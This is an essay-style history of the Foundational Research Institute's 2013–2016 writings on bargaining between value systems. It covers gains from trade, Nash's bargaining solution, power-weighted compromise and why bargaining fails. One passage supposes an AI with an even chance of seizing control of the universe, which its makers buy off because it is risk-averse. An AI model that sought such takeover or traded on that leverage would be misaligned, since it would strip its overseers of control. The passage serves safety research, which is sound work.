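# Compromise between value systems: the Foundational Research Institute's essays of 2013 to 2016 and the path to multiverse-wide cooperation

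## The institute, its aims and the ideas it started from

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that began in July 2013 and studied how to reduce suffering in the far future. Between 2013 and 2016 it published a series of essays, most of them by its co-founder Brian Tomasik, on what groups with different values could gain by bargaining instead of fighting for total control. The subject mattered to FRI because its members put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness and had to decide how to deal with the majority of people, who did not. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher at FRI, extended the idea of cooperation to agents in parts of the universe that can never affect one another. It is an open question whether the earlier essays led to that proposal or merely came before it. The group has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk since 2020.

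### From a volunteer project to a London charity

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, FRI had no expenses in 2013, because volunteers did all the work, and spent 28,422 US dollars in 2014. Tomasik writes in his résumé that he cofounded FRI, raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. The Center on Long-Term Risk's team page also lists as founders Jonas Vollmer, who later became its co-executive director, and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola.

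Tomasik had studied computer science and mathematics, and worked on Bing's search ranking at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. He had been posting essays on utilitarianism to his own website since June 2006. The *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a chronology on the site Timelines, records that he opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name the new organisation, and that he left Microsoft in October. The best known of the compromise essays dates from 26 July, so he wrote it while still working at Microsoft.

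The institute's relation to the Swiss effective altruism groups is harder to state exactly. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Two associations in Basel were involved, GBS Switzerland, which was a local chapter of a German foundation, and Effective Altruism Switzerland. Their successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation, says in its accounts that GBS Switzerland did the 2014 research "in collaboration with" FRI, which suggests that the two were separate bodies. By 2015 the associations were carrying out FRI's activities themselves, and that year they spent 72,261 Swiss francs on them, 6.5% of their total spending. GBS Switzerland described Brian Tomasik on its website as both FRI's director and "our researcher". In November 2015 GBS Switzerland handed all its activities and funds to the foundation, and FRI became one of the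 foundation's projects, alongside an animal-rights think tank and a scheme that raised money from poker players.

The foundation later wrote that "we founded" the institute in 2013. The foundation took over the associations' work only in late 2015, so "we" must mean the people and groups that came before it. FRI quickly became more important within the foundation. In 2016 the board gave it 438,622 of 877,918 francs in unrestricted donations, almost exactly half.

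The Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020. The group, which had by then moved to London, explained that its staff and some outsiders had found the old name confusing and grandiose, and that British law protects the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It put the word "suffering" in its tagline rather than its name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The Charity Commission for England and Wales registered the center as a charity on 7 July 2021, and operations moved to the new charity at the end of that year. The Swiss parent went into formal liquidation in December 2024 and ceased operations in 2025.

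### A minority view about the far future

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Suppose a policy would create a great many pleasant lives but also cause one person to be tortured for years. A classical utilitarian subtracts the pain from the pleasure and approves the policy if it creates enough pleasant lives. Someone with a suffering-focused view either rejects the policy or requires far more pleasant lives before approving it.

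FRI's official position on suffering was moderate. Gloor's *Our Mission*, which the institute's archive lists under June 2016, held that extreme suffering "cannot be outweighed easily by large amounts of happiness", and added that FRI also valued happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals. The concern covered animals and possible artificial minds as well as humans. Negative utilitarianism, a stricter view, counts only the reduction of suffering, and Tomasik's essays often test their conclusions against it. The difference matters for bargaining because a moderate shares many aims with the rest of the world, whereas a strict negative utilitarian may see little good in things that others value, such as settling other planets.

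Gloor's argument that such people should worry about the far future in particular starts from farm animals. Attitudes to animals have improved a great deal since the Middle Ages, when people tortured them for public amusement. But humanity now harms vastly more animals than ever, without anyone having to be malicious, because farming became efficient faster than people became careful. Gloor feared that space travel and artificial intelligence (AI) could repeat this pattern. He also expected a superintelligent AI to be very good at preserving its initial goals, so the values in force at the start might shape thousands or even millions of years.

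If the future may be settled early and on one group's terms, a minority has three options. The first is to fight, which in these essays seldom means violence and usually means trying to win outright, either in a political campaign or in a race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what human minds do. But a group with a one in twenty chance of winning has a nineteen in twenty chance of living under values that took no account of its own.

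A minority can also persuade others until it is no longer a minority. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, asked when persuasion helps society as a whole and when it only moves power from one camp to another. His example is a campaigner against the death penalty. If she wins people over with facts and arguments, most of them gain something even by their own standards, because they are glad to hold better-informed views. If she uses smears and ominous music, her side gains what the other side loses. He conceded that the line between fair and underhand persuasion depends on the hearer, and that some people do not want to be persuaded at all.

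It can instead bargain, giving up some of what it wants in return for concessions on the things it cares about most. Tomasik had serious reservations about space colonisation, but he was willing to let others pursue it because they cared about it so much, and he hoped they would accept safeguards against future suffering in exchange. He acknowledged that such deals could be unfair, because the share each side gets depends on its power. He wrote that "there seems no way around it", even though this offends the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say.

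A group can both persuade and bargain, but if it expects to win more supporters, it has reason to delay a deal. Tomasik thought that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small in 2013 and could grow a great deal, so he was unwilling to settle early for too little. Groups bargaining with such a movement have reason to make a deal sooner if they also expect it to grow.

### Five terms

The essays lean on a handful of ideas from economics and game theory.

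The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in four chance of paying 80 francs, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.25 × 80 = 20 francs. Tomasik scores each faction's complete victory as 100 and complete defeat as 0, so a faction with probability *p* of winning a fight expects 100*p* from it. This is the faction's disagreement point, the value it expects if talks fail, and it has no reason to accept a bargain worth less to it.

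*Diminishing returns* set in when each additional unit of something adds less than the one before. To a hungry person, the first loaf of bread might be worth 10, the second 6 and the third 2.

*Risk aversion* is the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average result, and diminishing returns are one source of it. The hungry person might have a choice between one loaf for certain and a coin toss for two loaves or none. Both options average one loaf, but the certain loaf is worth 10, while the toss is worth 8, half the value of two loaves (16). Insurance works on this principle. The company is more or less indifferent to risk over sums of a few million dollars and its customers are not, so both gain from the contract. Tomasik expected strong pressure towards compromise even where only one party is risk-averse.

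He counted negative utilitarians among the risk-averse because they want some computing power to study how to prevent suffering and have no wish to fill the cosmos with anything. That seems only half right. They may soon have all the resources they want for themselves, but they may still care just as much about what other people do with the rest. If a billion suffering minds are a thousand times as bad as a million, the returns from preventing them do not diminish for someone who has no other aim.

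A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If Ana gives Ben a coat she was about to throw away, Ben is warmer and Ana loses nothing. The bargains in the essays are meant to be Pareto improvements in expectation. Each side's expected outcome is better than its disagreement point, though a side that would have won the fight may end up with less than victory would have brought it. The institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, still uses the term, and its *About us* page lists "Safe Pareto Improvements" as one of its two research streams in 2026.

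The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two neighbours share a blocked ditch, and each can clear half of it. A neighbour who clears half loses 3 points in effort, and each neighbour gains 2 points from the cleared half. If both work, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one works, that neighbour ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. If neither works, both get 0. Each neighbour does better by 1 by idling, whatever the other does, so two neighbours who think only of that single afternoon leave the ditch blocked, though both would be better off if both worked.

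Tomasik compared the race to build the first AGI to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. In most rivalries, by contrast, the same parties meet again and can reward or punish each other for what happened last time. Cooperation that relies on such effects, whether through reciprocity, reputation or enforcement, is causal cooperation, the kind the 2013 essay discusses.

### The essays and their debts

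Each essay carries at its head the date on which Tomasik first wrote it. The main ones on compromise are these:

- *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), first written on 24 February 2013, five months before the institute existed, with major updates that November. It asks what a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would do to the chances of cooperation among the survivors.
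- *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, 26 July 2013, the theoretical centre of the series.
- *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, autumn 2013, a catalogue of measures drawn from political science, international relations, sociology and ethics.
- *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, 3 January 2014, a rough calculation of what work on international cooperation might achieve.
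- *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, 16 January 2014, which argues for helping groups with other values when it is cheap to do so.

Three more essays date from the same months. One discusses when sharing research with people whose values differ from one's own is worthwhile (4 June 2013), another discusses which kinds of intellectual progress to speed up (23 October 2013), and the third discusses international cooperation and an AI arms race (5 December 2013).

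Tomasik kept revising his essays for years, so their dates need some care. He last updated the web edition of *Gains from Trade* in February 2018, and its wording differs in places from the PDF's. In the PDF, compromise makes sense even for someone who gives no "weight" to what other agents want; in the web edition, the phrase is "intrinsic moral weight". The web wording is more careful, because the essay argues that other people's aims deserve weight for practical reasons. Tomasik sometimes changed his conclusions too. In February 2013 he thought that even strict negative utilitarians might have reason to prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes lead to war and war leads to reckless development of technology. In a note of 20 July 2015 he withdrew his support for efforts to reduce non-AGI extinction risks, and advised negative utilitarians to promote suffering-focused views and do research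 instead.

In the acknowledgements to *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik writes that a discussion with Caviola inspired the essay, that it "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman", and that writings by Jonah Sinick and Paul Christiano were also influential. He does not specify which writings. Christiano, who later became known for research on AI alignment, had started a blog called Rational Altruist in November 2012.

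Shulman was the largest influence and the hardest to trace. He had been a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in California that studies the risks of advanced AI. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists his July 2009 paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", whose subject is close to the AI race in Tomasik's examples. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers software copies of human brains and the pressures that would favour groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. This kind of cooperation is nearly the reverse of a bargain between strangers with opposed values, because copies of one mind start out wanting much the same things.

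The closest match is an abstract that Shulman wrote for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The PDF edition links to it where Tomasik credits Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. Shulman had therefore made one part of the argument two years before the essay. A single abstract hardly accounts for the phrase "draws heavily", and much of the influence probably came through conversation and unpublished notes.

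The central claim predates the institute's essays. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war, with terms that roughly follow each side's chance of winning. Tomasik's essay applies this reasoning to conflicts between moral outlooks over the long-term future.

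## 2013: why a bargain can beat a fight for total control

Tomasik opens *Gains from Trade through Compromise* with two factions. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wildlife habitats. Both are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything humanity can ever reach. The factions are equally strong, so each expects 50 points out of 100 from the race.

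A deal has to offer each side more than 50. Tomasik finds one by asking what the ecologists value. They may care more about the variety of species than the number of organisms, and more about big, majestic animals than termites and cockroaches. Some might even accept lifelike robot animals, or simulated wildlife that leaves out the suffering. So the welfarists propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists will miss least, and to keep some of every species. That is worth 60 to the welfarists. The ecologists lose more than half the animals but, on Tomasik's guess, only about 40% of what they value, so they also get about 60. Both sides then have about 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

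The second 60 is only a guess. Tomasik admits in a footnote that robots would not please everyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has written that he is glad to know there are predators in his woods, even if he never sees them, and that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. If most ecologists felt as Dennett does, the same offer might be worth 45 to them, and they would do better to race.

### Why the curve of possible deals bulges outward

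In this invented example, wildlife consists only of insects and large animals. The welfarists care about the number of sufferers, so they assign 80 of their 100 points to removing the insects and 20 to removing the large animals. The ecologists assign 30 points to keeping the insects and 70 to keeping the large animals. If the ecologists control everything, the welfarists score 0 and the ecologists 100, written (0, 100). Removing the insects changes the scores to (80, 70), so the welfarists gain 80 points and the ecologists lose 30. Removing the large animals as well changes them to (100, 0), so the welfarists gain only 20 more points while the ecologists lose another 70.

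On a graph, the line through these three points starts out shallow and then drops steeply, so it bulges away from the corner where both sides have nothing. This happens whenever the two sides rank the possible concessions differently, because they can start with the concessions that sacrifice little and leave out the ones that sacrifice a lot.

The expected outcomes of a fight lie on the straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0). If the welfarists win with probability *p*, they expect 100*p* and the ecologists expect 100(1 − *p*), for a total of 100 whatever the odds. The deal at (80, 70) adds up to 150. The space between the line and the curve shows what the parties can gain by agreeing.

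Suppose that the ecologists value every animal's survival exactly as much as the welfarists value its removal. One side then loses as much from each concession as the other gains, so the curve is a straight line and no deal improves on the fight. But if the parties can draw lots, the best deal is never worse than the fight, because they can agree to a lottery with the same odds as their race instead of racing. John Nash (1950) pointed out in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the modern theory of bargaining, that people who can reach two outcomes can also reach any average of them by agreeing on a lottery.

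### Planets for stars, and insurance

In the wildlife deal, each side keeps the part of the disputed thing that matters most to it. Tomasik describes two more sources of gain by treating value systems as traders in a market for stars, planets, algorithms and knowledge.

His example of exchange is a race between eudaimonia maximisers, who want to fill the cosmos with simulated flourishing minds, and paperclip maximisers, a stock example in AI safety of agents that want nothing except more paperclips. Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. For such an agent, a probability *p* of owning everything is worth exactly as much as owning a fraction *p* of everything for certain:

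*p* × utility(everything) = utility(*p* × everything)

For the purposes of analysis, each faction already owns a share of the cosmos in proportion to its odds of winning, and can trade that share. The paperclip makers need planets, which contain iron and carbon for steel. The eudaimonia maximisers need stars to power their simulations. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets, and the eudaimonia maximisers value each star at 0.9 points and each planet at 0.1, while the paperclip makers do the reverse. With even odds, each side in effect owns 50 stars and 50 planets, worth 45 + 5 = 50 points to it. If the eudaimonia maximisers trade all their planets for all the paperclip makers' stars, each side has 90 points.

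Nash had used the same kind of trade as an illustration. Bill and Jack have no money, so they barter. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and keeps a box, while Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife and keeps a hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, and Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9. Neither is risk-averse, and neither values additional goods less as he gets more. They gain because they value the goods differently. Jack's pen, for example, is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack.

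The arithmetic is the same as with the insects and the large animals. In the cosmic trade, however, neither side objects to what the other does with its planets, whereas ecologists and welfarists want incompatible things done with the same animals.

Insurance works differently, because the certainty of the deal has value. Tomasik suggests that many egoists would be content with one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten as backups. An egoist with a one-in-a-million chance of winning the whole cosmos can expect almost nothing from a fight. A compromise that gives her one copy takes almost nothing from the others, and its value to her is roughly the probability that it goes through. He imagines egoists banding together to reduce the effort of negotiating, like members of a group insurance plan, with better cover for those who have more power.

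Tomasik took the point about risk aversion from the abstract of Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, which concerned AI systems rather than moral factions. Shulman argued that, with a narrow class of exceptions, agents with very different goals will be risk-averse about resources. Such an AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning a conflict. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops the idea into a detailed proposal. It considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, its makers must offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If its utility from *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), about 394 dollars is enough, even when the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay.

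The example also shows that a faction that badly wants to avoid a gamble can expect to make concessions to do so. The deal insures the risk-averse AI, which is better off with its 394 dollars than with the gamble, but its makers keep virtually everything.

### When there is nothing to gain

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of controlling the future and a staple maximiser has a one-third chance. They could agree to divide all resources in those proportions. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that this would make neither better off, because risk-neutral agents with wholly exclusive aims value two thirds of everything the same as a two-thirds chance of everything. The two maximisers also can't gain by trading resources, because both want the same kinds.

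The footnote weakens the essay's earlier claim that one should expect a bulging curve whenever two sets of values are not complete polar opposites. A staple maximiser has no objection to paperclips, so its values are hardly the opposite of a paperclip maximiser's. But it would rather use the metal for staples, and that is enough to make the curve straight.

But the indifference holds only if the race uses up no resources. If each side would lose a tenth of its resources in the struggle, a deal saves that tenth, whatever the shape of the curve. Tomasik himself makes this point with the example of two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. They could take 50 each and avoid the injuries.

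Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is fairly discouraging about how far disagreements between the most ambitious moral views resemble the staple case. Some moral views are linear in resources, so that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, and don't discount what is far away or in the future. Two people with such views have little to offer each other if each has a different, exact idea of the best use of matter. People whose views look similar may even have less to trade than people whose views don't. If Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than from a deal with the other. The prospects are far better when one side is easy to satisfy. People with common-sense ideals could have the whole Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to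 total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, and each group would get nearly everything it wants.

Suffering reducers are somewhat unusual because much of what they want from others is restraint. Tomasik compares unwanted suffering to pollution. Many factions may want to run learning programs with "suffering subroutines", parts of a computation that might themselves suffer. Economists following Ronald Coase have argued that polluters and their neighbours can bargain to reach an efficient level of pollution. Negative utilitarians could likewise offer other factions some of the stars and planets they had a chance of winning, in return for using painless but slightly less efficient algorithms. In a smaller-scale example, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. After a long fight in the legislature, the law allows the algorithm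 only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. If painless methods are nearly as good most of the time, the company loses little and most of the suffering disappears.

He draws only a limited comparison with markets. The theorem that competitive markets are efficient assumes many buyers and sellers with good information, and a contest between a few value systems has neither. All these trades also need some way to enforce the deal, which may be missing once one faction controls everything.

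### Values as vectors

Tomasik also describes disagreement geometrically. He gives each thing that someone might value, such as happiness, knowledge, complexity or the number of paperclips, its own axis. A value system is then a vector of the weights it puts on them. A hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about happiness, has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), while somebody with broader interests might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). To score a change in the world, each of them multiplies the change along every axis by the matching weight and adds up the results. For a change of (+2, −1, +1, +4), the utilitarian gets 2 and the other person gets 0.94 × 2 − 0.19 + 0.28 = 1.97. Despite their different values, they nearly agree about this change, and the four extra paperclips affect neither score because both people give paperclips zero weight.

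The axes can also stand for policies, as in *Policy Tug-O-War*, a 2007 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson pictures a space of possible policies with thousands or millions of dimensions, where political camps play tug-of-war along only a few, such as the tax rate or the number of abortions. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson advises anyone who wants better policy to pull the ropes sideways, because few people will bother to resist. For example, a reformer could hold total taxes fixed and look for a better mix, instead of arguing about whether taxes should be higher or lower.

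Tomasik adapts this into a bargain. Two value systems disagree about one policy and agree about another, and the side that cares more about the shared aim concedes on the disputed one. Suppose the first side gives the two policies weights of (3, 1) and the second gives them (−1, 3). Moving both policies by 1 is worth 3 + 1 = 4 to the first side and −1 + 3 = 2 to the second, which accepts a loss on the first policy in exchange for a larger gain on the second. This goes further than Hanson's advice. Hanson's reformer succeeds by pulling in a direction where nobody else is pulling, whereas Tomasik's bargain requires one side to make a concession to the other.

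Could the vectors also show what the compromise should be? Adrian Hutter suggested to Tomasik that the length of a vector might stand for the number of people who hold a view, and Tomasik added that it might stand for their power. Adding the vectors would then give a power-weighted compromise. For a paperclip maximiser twice as strong as its staple-making rival, the sum is 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), so two thirds of the resources go to paperclips and one third to staples. (This works only as a recipe for dividing resources. An agent that tried to maximise 2 × paperclips + staples would make nothing but paperclips, a difficulty that matters for the weighted sums in Oesterheld's 2017 proposal.)

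The recipe fails once the parties have something to offer each other. Tomasik imagines a staple designed so that paperclips fit inside it. Staple makers would not normally bother to put any in, but they can offer to fill their staples with paperclips if they get more than a third of the resources. This offer improves their bargaining position even though their power has not changed.

Suppose the new design yields half a paperclip along with each staple, from the same resources. If the staple makers get half of all resources, they score 50 instead of the 33.3 they could expect from the race. The paperclip makers score 50 from their own half and 25 from the staples, for a total of 75 instead of 66.7. The sum of the vectors is (2, 1) with or without the new staple. Forethought calls such things "hybrid goods" and gives a more appealing example, in which people who value only bliss and people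 who mainly value wisdom agree to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

### Dividing the gain

Many divisions of resources, including a 50:50 split, would have left both the staple makers and the paperclip makers better off. In the appendix to his essay, Tomasik considers which deal the parties should choose. Game theorists call a deal individually rational if it gives every party at least its disagreement point, which here is what it could expect from the fight. They call the resulting allocation an imputation.

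Tomasik uses an illustrative curve for the ecologists and welfarists, *y* = 100 − *x*²/100, where *x* is the welfarists' score and *y* the ecologists'. With even odds, both sides would accept any point on the curve that gives each at least 50, so the welfarists can end up anywhere between 50 and 70.7. The original deal, at 60 each, lies slightly inside the curve, since the ecologists could have had 64 with the welfarists still at 60.

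To pick one point, Tomasik turns to the solution that Nash proposed. It maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The product looks arbitrary, but it follows from four fairly mild conditions:

- The parties do not settle for a deal if another would be better for both.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable.
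- If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Changing the units in which one side measures its satisfaction makes no difference.

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains, with units chosen so that each side gains 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that mixed a small chance of such a deal with (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the deals therefore fit into a large square, symmetrical between the two sides, with one edge along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable deals does not change the choice. Roth (1977) later showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that an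 axiom of individual rationality, roughly that both sides must come out ahead, can replace the first condition without changing the result.

Suppose now that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. The gains are *x* − 20 for the welfarists and *y* − 80 = 20 − *x*²/100 for the ecologists, so the solution maximises

(*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100).

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 100 gives 3*x*² − 40*x* − 2000 = 0, so *x* = (40 + √25,600)/6 = 33.3 and *y* = 88.9. Tomasik's essay gives (34, 88) because he tabulated the product at intervals of two points and took the largest entry, 118.16 at *x* = 34. The exact maximum is 118.5. With even odds, the equation is 3*x*² − 100*x* − 5000 = 0, so *x* = (100 + √70,000)/6 = 60.8 and *y* = 63.1. The table adds the case where the welfarists are stronger.

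| Chance of winning (welfarists, ecologists) | Acceptable range for welfarists | Nash solution (welfarists, ecologists) | Gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50 to 70.7 | 60.8, 63.1 | 10.8, 13.1 |
| 20%, 80% | 20 to 44.7 | 33.3, 88.9 | 13.3, 8.9 |
| 80%, 20% | 80 to 89.4 | 84.8, 28.1 | 4.8, 8.1 |

The two sides do not fare equally well even when they are equally strong, because of the formula. Its curve is exactly what results if the parties divide a single resource, with the ecologists valuing their share in proportion to its size and the welfarists valuing theirs at its square root. On this reading, the welfarists are risk-averse. With a 20% chance of winning, they happily settle for 11% of the resource, because that share is worth a third as much to them as total victory. A bargain weighted by power therefore does not necessarily divide resources in proportion to power,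 and the side that is easier to satisfy gets less.

Shares do match the odds in at least one case. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) models two players who can either divide a prize or fight for it by spending money on effort. The prize can be split in any proportion without loss, so the curve is straight, and the players gain from peace only by avoiding the cost of the fight. With a prize of 100 and odds of 20 to 80, they would expect 4 and 64 from fighting, after paying for their efforts, so a fight would waste 32. Nash's solution divides those 32 equally, which gives the players 20 and 80. This fits the rule Tomasik took from Fearon, that a settlement should roughly follow each side's chance of winning.

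Tomasik notes that the solution is more a recommendation than a prediction. If each side names the share it wants, every division in his table is an equilibrium, because a side that asks for less than the other leaves gets less than it could have, and a side that asks for more prevents a deal.

With three or more parties, there may be no stable way to divide the gains. Suppose that three factions can share 100 points if they all agree, but any two can secure 80 by shutting out the third. However they divide the 100, some pair will have no more than 66.7 between them and would do better to leave. When utility can pass from one party to another without loss, the usual formula is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the agreement over all the possible orders of joining. Here each faction gets 33.3, so any two could still gain by leaving. For cases where utility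 cannot pass freely, as between the ecologists and the welfarists, the game theorist Sergiu Hart compared three rival extensions of the theory, which can give different answers. Tomasik suggested only that one of them might come to seem the obvious choice as the future unfolds.

### The objection that might makes right

All these calculations start from each side's chance of winning, so a faction with more money, followers or technology gets more of what it wants. Many people will find this a repugnant way to settle moral questions. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who denied that giving people what their "threat advantage" can win them is a basis for political justice. Rawls thought accidents of history should not influence the principles by which a society lives.

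One of Tomasik's own examples shows how much depends on such accidents. Farmer Joe believes that African Americans should be slaves, and he does not want anyone to change his mind. A power-weighted compromise between Joe and his opponents would be more than 99% against slavery, because Joe's side is now so weak. In Virginia in 1750, the same rule would have overwhelmingly favoured slavery.

Tomasik did not claim that such outcomes are just, only that power-weighted deals are unavoidable, and he noted that people's own values can still give every organism equal weight. His position is hard to fault as advice to a weak faction, because welfarists who reject the unfair deal at 33.3 leave themselves and the animals they speak for with an expected 20. Rawls was asking which principles free and equal citizens should live by, not what a faction should do when nobody will treat it as an equal. Tomasik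 and Rawls can both be right, as long as people do not confuse the two questions. Tomasik saw that risk too, and remarked that some people who act on a compromise for practical reasons may come to think it is right in itself.

The claim that there is no way around power is stronger, and only partly true. A faction's chance of winning sets the least it will accept, but doesn't determine how the surplus is divided. When the odds are even, an equal deal at 61.8 each is on the curve and acceptable to both. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they will refuse the same deal because it would give them about 18 points less than they could expect from fighting.

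Real bargainers also seem to respond less to differences in power than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich had people bargain over a sum of money while varying what each would get if the talks failed. Their subjects responded to these changes only about half as much as predicted. Risk aversion could not explain this, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could. When Herbst and colleagues let players name their own demands, the weaker player in a peaceful settlement often got almost the whole surplus. When the experimenters proposed the Nash split, which gives the stronger player a larger share, the weaker player was more likely than the stronger one to reject it and fight. Dividing the surplus strictly according to power may therefore provoke a fight. However, these were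 laboratory games for modest sums, and factions competing for the entire future might be less generous, as might AI systems with no sense of fairness.

Laws and constitutions can also change what a party gets if talks fail. Suppose the rules guarantee the loser 30 points, whoever wins. On Tomasik's curve, victorious ecologists would then keep 91 points and victorious welfarists 83.7. At odds of 20 to 80, the welfarists can now expect 0.2 × 83.7 + 0.8 × 30 = 40.7 without any deal, twice as much as before, while the ecologists' expectation falls only from 80 to 78.8. The ecologists lose little because they give up few of their own points to provide the welfarists' first 30. The guarantee does require someone who can enforce it against a winner with an AGI. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that timing matters. It argues that if everyone bargained today, many people might get most of what they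 want from goods they soon have enough of, but that once they are very rich they may want ever more of everything and be harder to satisfy.

Some beings have no bargaining power under any rules. Forethought observes that past movements against oppression often succeeded because the victims organised, protested and went on strike, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day cannot do. In Tomasik's example, the animals count only because some humans care about them, and only in proportion to those humans' power. This is an uncomfortable basis for suffering-focused ethics, although a fight for total control would not let the animals represent themselves either.

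The more serious difficulty is that a party with power can use it to hurt the other. Nash's original paper dealt only with cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which is not true of a race for AGI. He later addressed two-person games in general in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), deriving a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Tomasik's scale, however, runs from 0 for defeat to 100 for victory, so it cannot represent outcomes worse than defeat. Forethought describes how such an outcome could arise if Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources.

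People who care most about suffering are especially vulnerable to threats. Suppose the ecologists in the 20-to-80 case could threaten, without losing anything themselves, to produce enough suffering to put the welfarists at −100. Under Nash's formula, the deal would then move from (33.3, 88.9) to about (8.8, 99.2). The welfarists would get less than half the 20 points they could have expected from an ordinary fight.

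## 2013: when bargaining fails

Tomasik saw that failures to compromise count against his argument. Bull seals fight over harems, countries go to war, and opposed lobby groups spend large sums cancelling each other out. He took one example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed in 2008 that charities for and against gun control should each give an equal sum to something both sides support, such as aid to poor countries, instead of spending it against each other. Tomasik had heard of couples who both stay at home on election day because their votes would cancel out, but he knew of no organisation that did the same with donations.

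He could only guess why. Each side may think that its own donations achieve more per dollar than the other's, or want to appear to think so. If one side really is more effective, the other would have to admit it by accepting a ratio other than one to one. The two sides' work may not cancel exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, provides many services besides lobbying. Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on.

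Tomasik wondered whether animals fail to compromise simply because evolution had not found a way to do it. In a footnote to his essay, he tested this with hawk-dove, a standard model of contests over food or mates in which hawks always fight and doves never do. The prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. He added an "own-cooperator", which fights hawks and doves but splits the prize with other own-cooperators.

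| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove | against an own-cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Own-cooperator | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Among own-cooperators, each animal gets 1, while a mutant hawk would get −1 and a mutant dove 0. Neither mutant can spread, so own-cooperation is an evolutionarily stable strategy. It can also spread when it is rare. Without it, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and both average 0.5. A rare own-cooperator also averages 0.5 against that mixture, and it does better than hawks and doves whenever it meets another own-cooperator.

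Given these payoffs, evolution should have found the strategy easily, so the table must leave out some obstacle. That obstacle may be the difficulty of recognizing other own-cooperators, since an animal that looked like one but fought could take the whole prize from every trusting partner.

### Reasons to bluff

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly. Suppose that two states dispute $100 and can go to war at a cost of $20 each, with even chances of winning everything. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. A rational explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides cannot find such a split or cannot keep to it, and not only that a state would gain from winning.

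If both states are sure they will win, each values war at $80 and the bargaining range disappears. But rational states would realise that they can't both be right, and could share what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons not to do so honestly. A state gets better terms if its rival believes it is determined to fight, so it has a reason to say so whether or not it is true, and the rival learns nothing from the claim.

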